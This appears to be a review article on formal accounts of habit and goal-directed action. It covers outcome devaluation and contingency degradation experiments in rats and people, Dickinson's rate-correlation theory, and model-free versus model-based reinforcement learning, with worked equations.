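# Formal accounts of habit and goal-directed action in learning agents

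## What separates a habit from a goal-directed action, and how it is tested

In the psychology of learning, a habit is a learned response that persists when its outcome has lost its value or no longer depends on the response. An animal or person performs a goal-directed action because they believe it will bring about an outcome they currently want, and they stop when either the belief or the desire goes. Psychologists drew the distinction in experiments on rats that press levers for food, and later extended it to monkeys and people. Most of the mathematics came from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents that learn from reward. Learning theorists largely agree on how to test for a habit but still disagree about what produces one, and there are at least six competing formal accounts.

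A hungry rat in a small chamber presses a lever that delivers food pellets, and over a few sessions it presses more and more. It may have learned that pressing brings pellets, which it wants. Or reward may have strengthened a link between the chamber and the movement of pressing (Edward Thorndike's "law of effect"), so that the chamber now triggers the movement and the pellet plays no part. As the philosophy lecture *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* points out, nobody can tell which by watching the rat press, because both explanations predict more pressing. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson argued in 1985 that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on the animal's training, so the kind of activity doesn't distinguish them either.

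By Dickinson's criteria, a goal-directed action depends on the animal's knowledge that the response causes the outcome, and on the outcome's value to the animal when it acts. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) uses the same two criteria, which correspond to a belief and a desire in philosophy. In a 2016 passage quoted in the course notes *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, Dickinson also required the two to interact in a way that "rationalizes the action as instrumental for attaining the goal". This requirement excludes the case of a rat that knows levers give pellets and wants pellets, but presses for an unrelated reason.

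### Devaluing the outcome

In an outcome devaluation test, experimenters make a trained outcome less wanted and then measure whether the response that produces it declines. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, illustrate the test with a three-phase experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981.

1. Train. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain. The other kind arrived free, whatever the rat did.
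2. Devalue. The experimenters took the lever away. They then paired one kind of pellet with illness until the rat refused to eat it.
3. Test. They put the lever back and counted presses, delivering no pellets of either kind.

Rats pressed less if the pellet they had worked for was now repellent than if the free pellet was.

The free pellets provided a control. Every rat had been ill, had acquired an aversion to a food it knew from training, and faced the same lever again. The groups differed only in whether pressing had produced the food they now disliked, so a general loss of appetite or a dislike of the chamber would have reduced pressing in both. Because the lever was absent in the second phase, no rat ever experienced a press followed by nausea. Drummond and Niv explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that this phase would not have changed a direct link between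 the chamber and pressing. To press less, the rat had to combine something it learned in the first phase (pressing gives this pellet) with something it learned in the second (this pellet is bad).

This is also why the test runs in extinction, with no outcomes delivered. If the lever still produced the spoiled pellets, the rat would press, get a food it now detests, and press less the next time. Punishment alone would explain the drop, so the experimenter would learn nothing about what the rat knew before the test.

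Rats tested in extinction respond less over time whether or not the outcome was devalued, and eventually every group stops. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that the length of the period analysed can therefore bias the result. The gap between valued and devalued responding is often widest early on, so a long window makes it easier to find no difference. They would like to see the full response curves over time, which papers do not always report.

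Revaluation can also raise an outcome's value. Dolan and Dayan describe thirsty rats that learned to press a lever, some for plain water and some for a sodium solution. When later deprived of salt, the rats trained with sodium pressed more than the others, even in extinction, an increase that illness or satiety cannot explain.

Experimenters devalue a food by pairing it with illness, usually through an injection of lithium chloride, or by letting the animal eat as much of it as it wants. With people, they often just announce that certain outcomes will now lose them points. Watson and colleagues note that a full stomach may act as a change of context and push an animal back towards goal-directed control, which is one reason researchers looking for habits tend to prefer the illness method.

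The result of a devaluation test is seldom all or nothing. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* stresses that devaluation reduced pressing in Dickinson's data but did not abolish it. Dickinson speculated that the remaining presses were habitual. If so, both processes can contribute to a single response at once. Studies of people often report a graded score, the number of responses for valued outcomes minus the number for devalued ones. Watson and colleagues recommend normalising this difference, because otherwise people who respond more overall get bigger scores for that reason alone.

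### Breaking the link between response and outcome

Contingency degradation leaves the outcome as desirable as ever and removes its dependence on the response. The experimenter starts giving pellets for nothing, until a pellet is as likely without a press as with one. In symbols, the contingency is

ΔP = P(outcome | response) − P(outcome | no response)

and the procedure raises the second probability until ΔP reaches zero. Say a press has a 5% chance of producing a pellet in any given second, and then a second without a press gets the same 5%. Pressing still "works" in that pellets continue to follow presses. It has merely stopped making any difference, and a rat that presses because pressing causes pellets should ease off.

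The contingency between pressing and water is hard to control because the rat's own rate of pressing can alter the probabilities involved. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, dealt with this by fixing two probabilities of water for each second, one if the rat had pressed and another if it had not. He trained 57 rats this way under various contingencies. Pressing declines as water without a press becomes more likely.

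But free food also fills the animal up and gives it something else to do. *Controlling one's world* describes a marmoset experiment that shows the usual way to control for these effects. Each monkey learned two actions that earned two different juices. In the critical sessions, the monkey also received free juice, which was either the same as the juice it was earning or the other one. It got extra drink in both conditions, but a goal-directed monkey should cut back more when the juices match, because it is then getting exactly what it was working for without having to act.

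Degradation tests whether an animal updates its causal knowledge when that knowledge becomes false, which devaluation does not. A rat can pass the devaluation test on old knowledge, because it needs to have learned only once that the lever gives pellets, and nothing in the test contradicts that belief. The two tests can give opposite results for the same animal. Rats with electrolytic lesions of the dorsal hippocampus, part of a brain structure important for memory, still worked less for a devalued food but were insensitive to a degraded contingency. Corbit, Ostlund and Balleine (2002) followed up that finding in *Sensitivity to Instrumental Contingency Degradation Is Mediated by the Entorhinal Cortex* and, as their title indicates, traced the sensitivity to the neighbouring entorhinal cortex.

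*Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* reports a similar split in rats given the drug MK-801 in connection with a session that reactivated their memory of the task. The rats remained sensitive to the value of the outcome, but their sensitivity to contingency seemed impaired. The paper suggests that the surviving behaviour may have been Pavlovian approach, in which the rats were drawn to a place that signalled food without any belief about what their responses caused. Such approach also weakens when the food loses its value. A drop in responding after devaluation is therefore good evidence that the outcome matters to the animal, but weaker evidence that the animal knows what its response does.

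One weakness of degradation tests is that outcomes keep arriving, so the animal can learn during the procedure. An agent with no causal knowledge, which only tallied how much reward followed pressing and how much followed waiting, would also eventually press less. How quickly pressing declines therefore matters more here than in an extinction test.

### States, values and policies

The formal accounts of habit share a small vocabulary from reinforcement learning. A state, s, is the agent's situation as far as the agent can tell. For the rat, the state is the chamber with its lever. An action, a, is something the agent can do in that state. A reward, r, is a number for how good the immediate result is. Psychologists call the result itself, such as a food pellet, an outcome, o. A pellet is worth more to a hungry rat than to a full one, so the outcome needs a separate symbol for its present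 worth, u(o), which is the reward.

A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If π(press | chamber) = 0.9, the rat in its chamber presses nine times in ten. An action value, Q, is the total future reward that the agent can expect after taking an action in a state. Since that total depends on what the agent does next, an action value always belongs to some policy:

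Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward for taking action a in state s, the later rewards are those the agent receives while following π, and E is the expected value. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

A model is knowledge of what leads to what. It consists of the probability P(o | s, a) that an action produces a given outcome and the probability T(s′ | s, a) that it leads to a given next state s′, together with the worth of each outcome. An agent with a model can work out an action value when it needs one:

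Q^π(s, a) = Σₒ P(o | s, a) u(o) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) Q^π(s′, a′)

The first term is the expected worth of the immediate outcome, and the second is the value of wherever the action leads, given what the agent will do there. Theorists call this way of choosing model-based. A model-free agent learns values, or a policy, directly from the rewards it has experienced, without using a model.

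The terms before the plus sign express both of Dickinson's criteria. P(o | s, a) represents the knowledge that the response causes the outcome, and u(o) is the outcome's present value. Devaluation changes only u, while contingency degradation changes only P, mainly for the case in which the animal does not respond.

The term after the plus sign contains π, which leads to a property that is easy to confuse with habit. Learning is policy-specific if it concerns the policy the agent has practised and does not show what another policy would achieve. For example, a press might open a door to a second compartment, with water worth 0.2 on the left and a pellet worth 1 on the right. A rat that always turns left will learn that a press is worth 0.2, ignoring γ. That value is correct for a rat that turns left, but the rat cannot tell from it that pressing and then turning right is worth 1.

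Policy-specific learning covers only some courses of action, but it need not be insensitive to outcomes, which would mean failing to register that rewards have changed. The left-turning rat might remember that its usual route ends in water. If the water were spoiled, the rat could lower the value of the press from 0.2 to 0 at once, while still not knowing about the pellet on the right. Learning can also be insensitive to outcomes without being policy-specific. Some learning rules estimate what an action would be worth if the agent behaved as well as possible afterwards, even while it is following a different policy. An agent with such a rule could store a value of 1 for pressing after a few exploratory right turns, and that value would still be 1 after the experimenter had ruined the pellets.

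### A lever and a chain

A simpler case, with one state and two actions, is enough to compare most of the accounts. Each choice ends the trial, so an action's value is the expected worth of its immediate outcome. After training, the experimenter devalues the pellets.

| Action | Outcome | Worth in training | Worth after devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the lever | Pellet | 1 | 0 |
| Pull the chain | Sucrose | 0.8 | 0.8 |

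During training the lever is the better choice, and an agent that learns from reward comes to press it most of the time. After devaluation, an agent with a model multiplies the probabilities it learned in training by the outcomes' new worths, gets 0 for the lever and 0.8 for the chain, and switches to the chain without further trials. An agent that has stored only a value of 1 for the lever keeps pressing it. It cannot correct that value by reasoning because, as Drummond and Niv explain, the value is a sum with no record of its components, so the agent cannot tell that the 1 came from pellets.

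The same numbers can illustrate degradation. The pellet is still worth 1, but the agent now receives one on every trial, whatever it does. Pressing then yields a total of 1 and pulling the chain yields 1.8, so an agent with an accurate model pulls the chain.

Experimenters have used this arrangement with animals. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical devaluation study in which an animal earns food pellets and sucrose solution by pressing a lever and pulling a chain, and then has free access to one of the two until it is sated. Rats that learn two responses for two outcomes tend to stay sensitive to devaluation, so an experimenter who wanted to produce a habit would train a single response. The example is therefore more useful for showing the calculation than for predicting what a rat will do.

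### What a failure to change leaves open

Both tests identify a habit by a response that stays the same after the outcome loses value or the contingency is removed. Watson and colleagues regard this reliance on a lack of change as the main difficulty with the method, since an animal can fail to change for reasons unrelated to habit. It may be confused, it may never have learned which response produced which outcome, or it may have noticed that rewards have stopped and be trying things out. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* distinguishes three faults that can impair goal-directed action: in the causal knowledge, in the value of the outcome, or in combining the two.

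Animal experiments are often small, so they can easily miss a real effect. Group averages can cause the opposite error, by suggesting that an effect found in some participants holds for all of them. In a human study by Pool and colleagues (2021), about a third of the participants responded more for the valued food, and the rest responded about equally for both foods. The group as a whole still showed a significant difference, so researchers using a conventional analysis would have concluded that everyone was goal-directed.

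Some researchers define habits positively, by the features they have. Health psychologists ask people how automatic a behaviour feels, and skill researchers measure how fast people perform it. But Watson and colleagues observe that many of these approaches give no clear threshold for when an action becomes a habit, whereas the devaluation test at least gives a criterion.

A negative criterion also fits any mechanism that leaves behaviour where it was. Versions of most of the six accounts appear in the collection of papers that Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, introduce, and these editors doubt that a single kind of representation will cover every case. Each account has its own reason why the rat still presses for a worthless pellet:

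- On the stimulus–response account, the chamber triggers pressing through a link that past reward strengthened and that contains no trace of the pellet.
- If habits are stored action values, the rat prefers the lever because of a number learned from past rewards, which devaluation has not yet touched.
- Repetition without value means that each press makes the next one likelier, whatever follows it.
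- In the action-sequence account the rat chooses a whole run of movements with a goal in view, and then each movement sets off the next with no check on the outcome.
- Theories of default policies treat past behaviour as a baseline that is costly to leave, so that the rat changes course only when the gain exceeds the cost.
- Others hold that the apparent habit is goal-directed after all, and that the rat is pursuing a goal, or acting on a belief, which the experimenter did not think to change.

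## Stimulus–response associations beside a goal-directed system

Under Thorndike's law of effect, as Bouton (2021) explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, an animal responds reflexively to a situation once reward has tied the response to it. A bare version of the rule, for a situation s and a response a, is

Δw(s, a) = αr

where w is the strength of the association, r is the reward, and α is a learning rate that sets how much one experience counts. The reward acts at the moment of learning and leaves behind only a larger w, which holds no record that the reward was a pellet. Devaluation with the lever absent therefore leaves w as it was, and the rat should slow down only as unrewarded presses weaken the association.

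This mechanism needs no calculation at the moment of choice, and Bouton notes that automatic responding leaves working memory free for other things. It also fits a good deal of evidence. Well-trained rats keep pressing for a pellet that they would refuse if someone offered it to them. A response associated with one situation should also weaken in another, and Thrailkill and Bouton found that habitual pressing declined when they moved rats to a different chamber.

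The law of effect cannot explain why rats in Adams and Dickinson's 1981 experiment pressed less once the pellet they had worked for became repellent. But a purely goal-directed theory cannot easily explain why other rats keep pressing after the same change. In 1985, Dickinson kept the law of effect and added a second, goal-directed system. *Actions and Habits* (2018) sets out a version in which the two systems run in parallel and their effects on behaviour add up. The goal-directed system supplies the belief and desire that Dickinson's criteria require, while the stimulus–response system works as Thorndike described. Such a theory must also explain why different systems dominate in different rats.

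### Ratio and interval schedules

Perez and Dickinson recount that the first attempts to show a devaluation effect in rats pressing levers all failed. Those experiments used interval schedules, on which a pellet becomes available after a delay and the first press after that collects it. Adams and Dickinson succeeded with a ratio schedule, on which pellets depend on the number of presses. In the variable form they used, every press has the same chance of producing a pellet, however long the rat has waited.

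In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues compared the schedules by matching each rat on a ratio schedule to a partner on an interval schedule, so that both had the same chance of a pellet per press. Devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained ones. The result was the same when they matched pellets per minute instead. Interval-trained rats press more slowly, so in this second comparison the ratio-trained rats got fewer pellets per press than their partners, but they were still the goal-directed ones. The probability that a press produces a pellet therefore can't be the main reason pressing is goal-directed, although it determines the strength of response–outcome learning in many theories.

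The same animal's sensitivity to devaluation can differ between schedules. In *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions*, intact mice learned to press on a ratio schedule in one setting and an interval schedule in another. After devaluation, they pressed less only in the ratio setting. The difference between settings was statistically borderline (p = 0.05), but Perez and Dickinson cite several other replications of the schedule effect.

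People also respond differently to ratio and interval schedules. Reed (2001) asked participants in a fictional investment task how far pressing the space bar caused the outcome. They gave higher ratings after ratio training, even when he matched the probability or the rate of outcomes. *Human instrumental performance in ratio and interval contingencies* (Pérez-Riveros, Aitken and colleagues, 2016) discusses a related finding that people respond faster on ratio schedules when the probability of reward is matched.

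Stimulus–response theorists have an explanation for the difference in speed. The longer a rat pauses on an interval schedule, the more likely a pellet is waiting, so the schedule rewards long pauses and the rat learns to pause. This would account for slow pressing even if the rat knows nothing about causes, but it doesn't explain why slow pressers should ignore devaluation.

### Correlating presses with pellets

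Dickinson's explanation was that animals learn what a response causes by noticing whether they get more when they do more. Let B be the number of presses per minute and Y the number of pellets per minute. On a ratio schedule

Y = nB

where n is the chance of a pellet per press. For an interval schedule Perez and Dickinson give a widely accepted approximation

Y = B / (tB + a)

where t is the average delay and a depends on how the animal spaces its presses. With n = 0.1, a rat that goes from 10 presses a minute to 40 goes from 1 pellet a minute to 4. With a delay of half a minute and a = 1, the same effort takes it from 1.67 pellets to 1.90, a gain of 14%.

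The animal has to detect this relation from its own recent experience. In the theory its memory holds a fixed number of time windows, each with a count of responses and a count of outcomes. When a new window enters memory, the oldest drops out. The animal computes the correlation across the windows it holds:

ρ = Σ(Bᵢ − B̄)(Yᵢ − Ȳ) / √[Σ(Bᵢ − B̄)² · Σ(Yᵢ − Ȳ)²]

where Bᵢ and Yᵢ are the counts in window i, and B̄ and Ȳ are their averages. The table works this out for invented counts in four one-minute windows. The ratio schedule pays one press in ten on average, and the interval schedule makes a pellet available every 30 seconds on average.

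| Window | Ratio, early in training | Interval, early in training | Ratio, after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 presses, 1 pellet | 10 presses, 2 pellets | 39 presses, 4 pellets |
| 2 | 20 presses, 3 pellets | 20 presses, 1 pellet | 41 presses, 4 pellets |
| 3 | 30 presses, 2 pellets | 30 presses, 3 pellets | 40 presses, 5 pellets |
| 4 | 40 presses, 4 pellets | 40 presses, 2 pellets | 40 presses, 3 pellets |
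| ρ | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0 |

In the interval column, pellets become available as time passes, and chance variation in their timing is much larger than the small benefit of pressing faster. (A correlation doesn't measure slope, so ρ would be high on the interval schedule too if the 14% gain came without this noise.) In the last column, after long training, the rat presses at a high and nearly constant rate, so its memory no longer includes periods when it pressed little and got few pellets. One press in ten still earns a pellet, but the rat's memory contains almost no evidence of this.

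Goal-directed strength, g, is this correlation multiplied by what the outcome is worth now. In the notation of the previous section:

g = ρ · u(o)

The correlation represents the belief, and u(o) represents the desire. If devaluation reduces u(o) to zero, g immediately becomes zero too.

The stimulus–response system ignores rates. In the version that appeared in *Psychological Review* in 2020, *A theory of actions and habits*, it learns from prediction error, which is the gap between the reward that arrives and the reward that earlier learning predicts, and it learns when an outcome closely follows a response. The simplest rule of this type raises the stimulus–response strength, h, by α(1 − h) after a rewarded press and lowers it by βh after an unrewarded one. If a press pays off with probability p, then h settles at

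h = pα / [pα + (1 − p)β]

With equal learning rates and one press in ten rewarded, h would settle at only 0.1, which is too weak to sustain brisk pressing. If the learning rate for rewarded presses is a hundred times the rate for unrewarded ones, h settles at 0.92. The rule does not include the pellet's value to the rat at the time of the test.

The total tendency to respond is the sum, g + h. Suppose a pellet is worth 1 and h has reached 0.1 early in training. Devaluation then cuts the total from 0.9 to 0.1 on the ratio schedule, and from 0.42 to 0.1 on the interval schedule. After long training on the ratio schedule, g is 0 and h is 0.92, so devaluation does not change the total. The sum also explains why ratio schedules produce faster pressing at matched probabilities of reward, because h is about the same on both schedules and g is larger on the ratio schedule. Other two-system theories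 instead use an arbitration rule that favours the controller whose value estimates are less uncertain.

The correlation a rat computes depends heavily on the length of the time windows it compares. Ten-second windows would give a different correlation from whole sessions, and a devaluation test does not reveal which length the rat uses. Bouton also observes that, although the rate-correlation idea has become dominant, surprisingly few experiments have tested whether a falling correlation turns an action into a habit as practice continues.

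### Damage that changes one kind of control

If two systems drive the same response, damage to one should leave the animal able to respond but change how it reacts when the reward is devalued. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (Killcross and Coutureau, 2003) compared rats with lesions in one of two neighbouring prefrontal areas, the prelimbic or the infralimbic, after limited and extended training. Intact rats adjusted to devaluation after limited training but not after extended training. Rats with prelimbic lesions did not adjust even after limited training, whereas rats with infralimbic lesions still adjusted after extended training.

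Yin, Knowlton and Balleine found a similar pair of regions in the dorsal striatum, a structure deeper in the brain. They trained rats on interval schedules until intact rats pressed just as much after the food was paired with illness. Rats with lesions on the outer (dorsolateral) side pressed less for the devalued food. Lesions towards the back of the inner (dorsomedial) side had the opposite effect in rats that had learned two responses for two foods. These rats no longer favoured the response whose food had not been devalued, and they did not react normally when the experimenters degraded the contingency.

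*The role of the anterior, mediodorsal, and parafascicular thalamus in instrumental conditioning* gives evidence against the idea that such lesions simply make rats worse at learning to press. The experimenters cut the communication between the prelimbic cortex and the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, by damaging the cortex on one side and the thalamus on the other and severing the fibres that join the hemispheres. These rats learned to press about as quickly as the controls, but devaluation affected the two groups differently (p = 0.026).

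Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, found that rats with medial prefrontal lesions did not slow their pressing when the same number of rewards came without pressing, but learned normally to hold back when pressing prevented the reward. This selective impairment in adjusting to contingency fits a two-system theory, because an animal could learn to hold back if reward strengthened whatever it did instead of pressing.

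The division of labour between the prelimbic and infralimbic areas is less clear than the early results suggested. Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009) call the prelimbic role "transient" in the title of *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*. In an experiment by Shipman and colleagues, which Bouton reviews, temporarily silencing the prelimbic area reduced a moderately trained response, and silencing the infralimbic area reduced an extensively trained one, as expected. But devaluation tests indicated that both responses were goal-directed. Bouton concludes that the infralimbic area may matter for any extensively trained response, whether or not it is a habit.

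The lesions give good evidence that at least two partly separate influences control lever pressing. They give much weaker evidence about what is stored in the influence that is insensitive to devaluation. A stimulus–response association would keep a rat pressing for a devalued pellet, but so would a circuit that stored the value of each action as a single number.

### Two responses and two outcomes

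Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) showed that long training on an interval schedule can fail to produce a habit, even though it should be ideal for doing so. They gave hungry rats a choice between two levers, one for grain pellets and one for a sugar solution, both on interval schedules. Another group had a single lever for one of the foods and received the other food free at the same rate. After matched training, devaluing a food reduced the corresponding response in the rats with a choice, even when only one lever was present at the test. The single-lever rats responded at similar rates whether the devalued food was the one they had earned or the free one. Perez and Dickinson argue that the explanation in terms of pauses cannot account for this difference between the groups, because the response was on the same interval schedule in both, and that schedule rewarded the same pauses.

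Their own theory can. A rat working at one lever is not pressing the other, so its press counts for each lever keep varying however long training lasts. Suppose that in four successive minutes it presses the grain lever 40, 0, 30 and 10 times and gets 2, 0, 2 and 1 pellets. The correlation between presses and pellets is 0.95, compared with 0.32 for the single interval lever in the table. Because the rat moves between levers, it continues to experience periods when it neither presses a lever nor gets that lever's reward, which steady pressing on a single lever would eliminate.

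Kosaki and Dickinson gave both groups two foods, so variety of food alone doesn't explain the result. But only the rats with a choice had to earn both, and animals may process outcomes they earn differently from those they receive without responding.

The evidence on training with two outcomes is also mixed. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, many studies find no habit even after extensive training, including a classic experiment in which rats learned two actions for two foods. But Bar Or and Klavir (2021), in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, overtrained mice on two levers and two rewards, and report that extensively practised actions no longer adapted when a reward lost its value. The rate-correlation theory allows for both results, since mice could settle into a fixed routine on two levers. Testing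 that explanation would require checking the pressing records to see whether the animals that became habitual were the ones whose rates had stopped varying.

### Habits that become goal-directed again

Experiments from Bouton's laboratory, including some on how habits form, are harder for the theory to explain. Thrailkill and colleagues trained rats to press a lever only while a 30-second tone was on. Presses and pellets were both plentiful during the tone and scarce outside it, so they should have stayed correlated. As the theory predicts, the rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas about 360 can be enough to form a habit when the lever is always available.

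The rate-correlation theory would predict that. But the experimenters then compared rats that could earn a pellet in every tone with rats that could earn one in only half the tones, keeping the total number of rewarded presses equal. Only the rats with a pellet in every tone formed a habit. Both groups pressed during the tone and very little outside it, so the correlation over the whole session does not obviously explain the difference. The correlation within the tones does not clearly explain it either, because withholding pellets from a random half of the tones does not make the pellets depend more on pressing. Bouton proposes that animals stop attending to a response once its reward is fully predictable, and that the response then becomes a habit. However, when the cue was the insertion of the lever into the chamber, rats formed habits under either arrangement, which is an exception to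 his proposal.

Other experiments made habitual responses goal-directed again. Rats had long training with either grain or sucrose pellets, and then half of them had one session in which they received the other kind. The experimenters next devalued the original pellets. The rats that had received both kinds then pressed less, while the others pressed as before. In another experiment, giving overtrained rats an unfamiliar and irrelevant food in their home cages for 30 minutes just before the test was enough to make their pressing sensitive to devaluation.

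A change of place can have the same effect. Steinfeld and Bouton trained rats to press a lever, briefly in one chamber and then extensively in a second. After devaluation in both chambers, the rats pressed out of habit in the second chamber but were goal-directed in the first. In a related experiment, rats were also goal-directed in a third chamber where they had never pressed the lever.

These results are evidence against the idea that long training removes an animal's knowledge of what its response does. In the theory, ρ has fallen to about zero by the end of training, and Bouton objects that Perez and Dickinson explicitly assume that habit learning erases the earlier knowledge. The rat has no new data from which to recompute a correlation, because a surprising meal in the home cage involves no lever pressing and the test that follows delivers no pellets. A weaker stimulus–response association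 in a new chamber is not enough to explain the results either. If h fell and g were already zero, the rats would press less whatever the pellets were worth, but rats whose pellets were still good pressed more than rats whose pellets had been devalued. Rats with infralimbic lesions present a similar problem, since they adjusted to the value of the food after the same long training that makes intact rats insensitive to it.

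Dickinson's two-system theory does not require habit learning to erase goal-directed knowledge. As Bouton acknowledges, other versions by Dickinson, Balleine and their colleagues let the two kinds of learning coexist, so the knowledge could reappear once something weakened the habit. Bouton's own scheme is also a two-system theory, in which the rat keeps both associations. In the setting where the rat formed the habit, the link from situation to response suppresses the link from response to outcome, and elsewhere the suppression lifts. He models this on extinction, in which an animal that has stopped responding in one place often starts again in another. The scheme fits his experiments well, though nearly all of them come from one laboratory and use similar interval schedules. It also relies on a broad notion of context, which can include the passage of time, drug states, hunger, stress and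 other behaviour, so it is hard to predict which changes should restore goal-directed control and which should leave a habit in place.

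## Habits as stored action values

A rat could also keep pressing for a worthless pellet because it has stored an estimate of how much reward pressing brings, and nothing has changed that estimate. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) built this idea into a theory with two controllers, one model-free and one model-based. Behaviour is habitual when it follows the model-free controller's stored values, and goal-directed when it follows the values that the model-based controller computes.

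The theory drew on research into dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Bursts of activity in dopamine neurons resemble the error term in model-free learning, so many neuroscientists already thought the brain learned values this way. But *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, also published in 2005 by the same three authors, called model-free theories an incomplete picture of how animals control their actions, since psychologists had long argued for at least two systems.

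### Learning a value from rewards

When each choice ends the trial, the model-free rule is

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the stored value of the action just taken, α is again the learning rate, and r − Q is the prediction error. The value goes up when the reward is larger than expected and down when it is smaller.

Suppose α is 0.1, the value Q of pressing starts at 0, and every press earns a pellet worth 1. The first press raises Q to 0.1 and the second to 0.19. After n presses, Q is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.65 after 10 presses and 0.995 after 50.

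This rule is close to the stimulus–response rules of the previous section. Thorndike's basic rule, Δw = αr, keeps strengthening the association with every reward, whereas here learning slows as the reward becomes expected. The rate-correlation theory's rule for stimulus–response strength, h, is even closer, and is identical if its two learning rates are equal and rewards are either 1 or 0. The main difference is that a stored value is an amount of expected reward, so an agent can compare it directly with the value a planner computes for the same action.

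In the lever-and-chain example, suppose the agent has also pulled the chain 50 times for sucrose worth 0.8, so that it has stored a value of 0.796 for pulling. It chooses by a common rule called softmax, which favours the better action without always taking it:

P(press) = e^(βQ(press)) / [e^(βQ(press)) + e^(βQ(pull))]

The number β, which is 5 in the table, determines how strongly the agent favours the action with the higher value. The experimenter devalues the pellets away from the lever and the chain.

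| Learner | Value of pressing | Value of pulling | Chance of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free, before devaluation | 0.995 | 0.796 | 73% |
| Model-free, after devaluation | 0.995 | 0.796 | 73% |
| Model-based, before devaluation | 1 | 0.8 | 73% |
| Model-based, after devaluation | 0 | 0.8 | 2% |

The model-free learner has not pressed since devaluation, so it has had no prediction error from which to learn.

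The model-free learner will also press less in an extinction test. Each unrewarded press multiplies the stored value by 0.9, and after three presses it is 0.725, below the value of the chain. This decline doesn't depend on the pellet's worth, so the account predicts that pressing will fall equally fast in the devalued and non-devalued groups.

Contingency degradation has a similar effect. When a free pellet arrives on every trial, pulling the chain yields a total of 1.8. The model-free learner learns this only by pulling the chain, and its stored value for pulling doesn't exceed its value for pressing until the third pull. If it rarely tries the chain, it may keep pressing for a long time.

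### Rewards that come later

Rats usually have to do more than press. The pellet drops into a food tray, which experimenters call the magazine, and the rat must go there to eat it. The press itself brings no reward, so the learner needs a rule that gives it credit for what comes later:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent takes there. The rule uses the stored value of that action in place of all the reward still to come.

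With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the first pellet raises the value of entering the magazine to 0.1 but leaves pressing at 0, because entering had no value yet when the rat pressed. On the second trial, the value of pressing rises to 0.01. After ten trials, entering has a value of 0.65 and pressing only 0.26. A model-based learner can work out after one rewarded trial that pressing leads to food. Daw and colleagues call the model-free method data-inefficient because a reward takes many trials to affect the values of actions that come well before it.

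The same delay keeps the value of pressing unchanged during devaluation. A rat that eats the spoiled pellets may learn, even without a model, that the state of having a pellet is now worth less, but the value of pressing changes only after the rat presses again.

### Why the rat cannot take a stored value apart

On average, the multi-step rule stops changing a value when

Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

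Writing out the expected value gives the Bellman equation, the two-part equation for Q^π from the first section. Its right-hand side contains how much each outcome is worth, how likely it is, and the agent's policy. A model-free learner experiences only their combined effect, as a series of rewards, and stores the average.

Take again the press that opens a door to a compartment with water on the left and a pellet on the right. If the rat turns right with probability p, and γ = 1, then

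Q^π(press) = (1 − p) · u(water) + p · u(pellet)

If water is worth 0.2, a pellet is worth 1, and p = 0.5, the value of the press is 0.6. A second rat that always turns left, for water it values at 0.6, has the same stored value. If the experimenter spoils the pellets so that they are worth 0, the correct value falls to 0.1 for the first rat, which turns both ways, but stays at 0.6 for the second. Neither rat can tell from the stored 0.6 alone how to revise it, because that requires knowing p and the worth of each outcome separately.

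The learned value is policy-specific for the same reason. The rat can't use it to work out what pressing would be worth if the rat always turned right, because that requires the pellet's worth alone, and the stored value averages the pellet's worth with the water's. The rat may also have stored values for the two turns, but without a model it doesn't know that pressing leads to the place where it could make them.

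A variant called Q-learning replaces the action the agent actually takes next with the best one available:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

This rule is of the kind mentioned in the first section. It estimates the values of the best policy even while the agent follows another one, provided the agent tries the alternatives often enough. What it learns is therefore not strictly specific to the policy the agent follows. But the rule still takes the maximum over values learned from old rewards, so after the pellets are spoiled, the stored value of the press stays at 1 until new experience corrects it.

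Daw and colleagues used a form of Q-learning for their model-free controller, so it was not limited to learning the value of the policy it had practised. That limit therefore does not explain why the habits in their simulations are insensitive to changes in outcomes.

### Letting the more certain estimate decide

*Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) points out that reinforcement-learning models usually come with the assumption that the agent's goal is to maximise expected cumulative reward. An agent with that goal and unlimited computing power would have no reason to keep stored values, because planning uses experience more efficiently. Daw and colleagues propose that stored values are useful because the tree of possible futures is often too large to search, and a planner that ignores some branches will make mistakes. Looking up a stored number is easy and adds no such error.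 On their view, both controllers serve the same rational ends, and habits are not impulses that interfere with reason.

Each controller therefore keeps a range of plausible values for every action instead of a single estimate. The variance of that range measures the controller's uncertainty. Arbitration then proceeds as follows:

1. Both controllers estimate the value of each available action and the variance of that estimate.
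2. For each action, the agent adopts the estimate with the smaller variance.
3. The agent chooses among the actions by softmax, using the adopted values.

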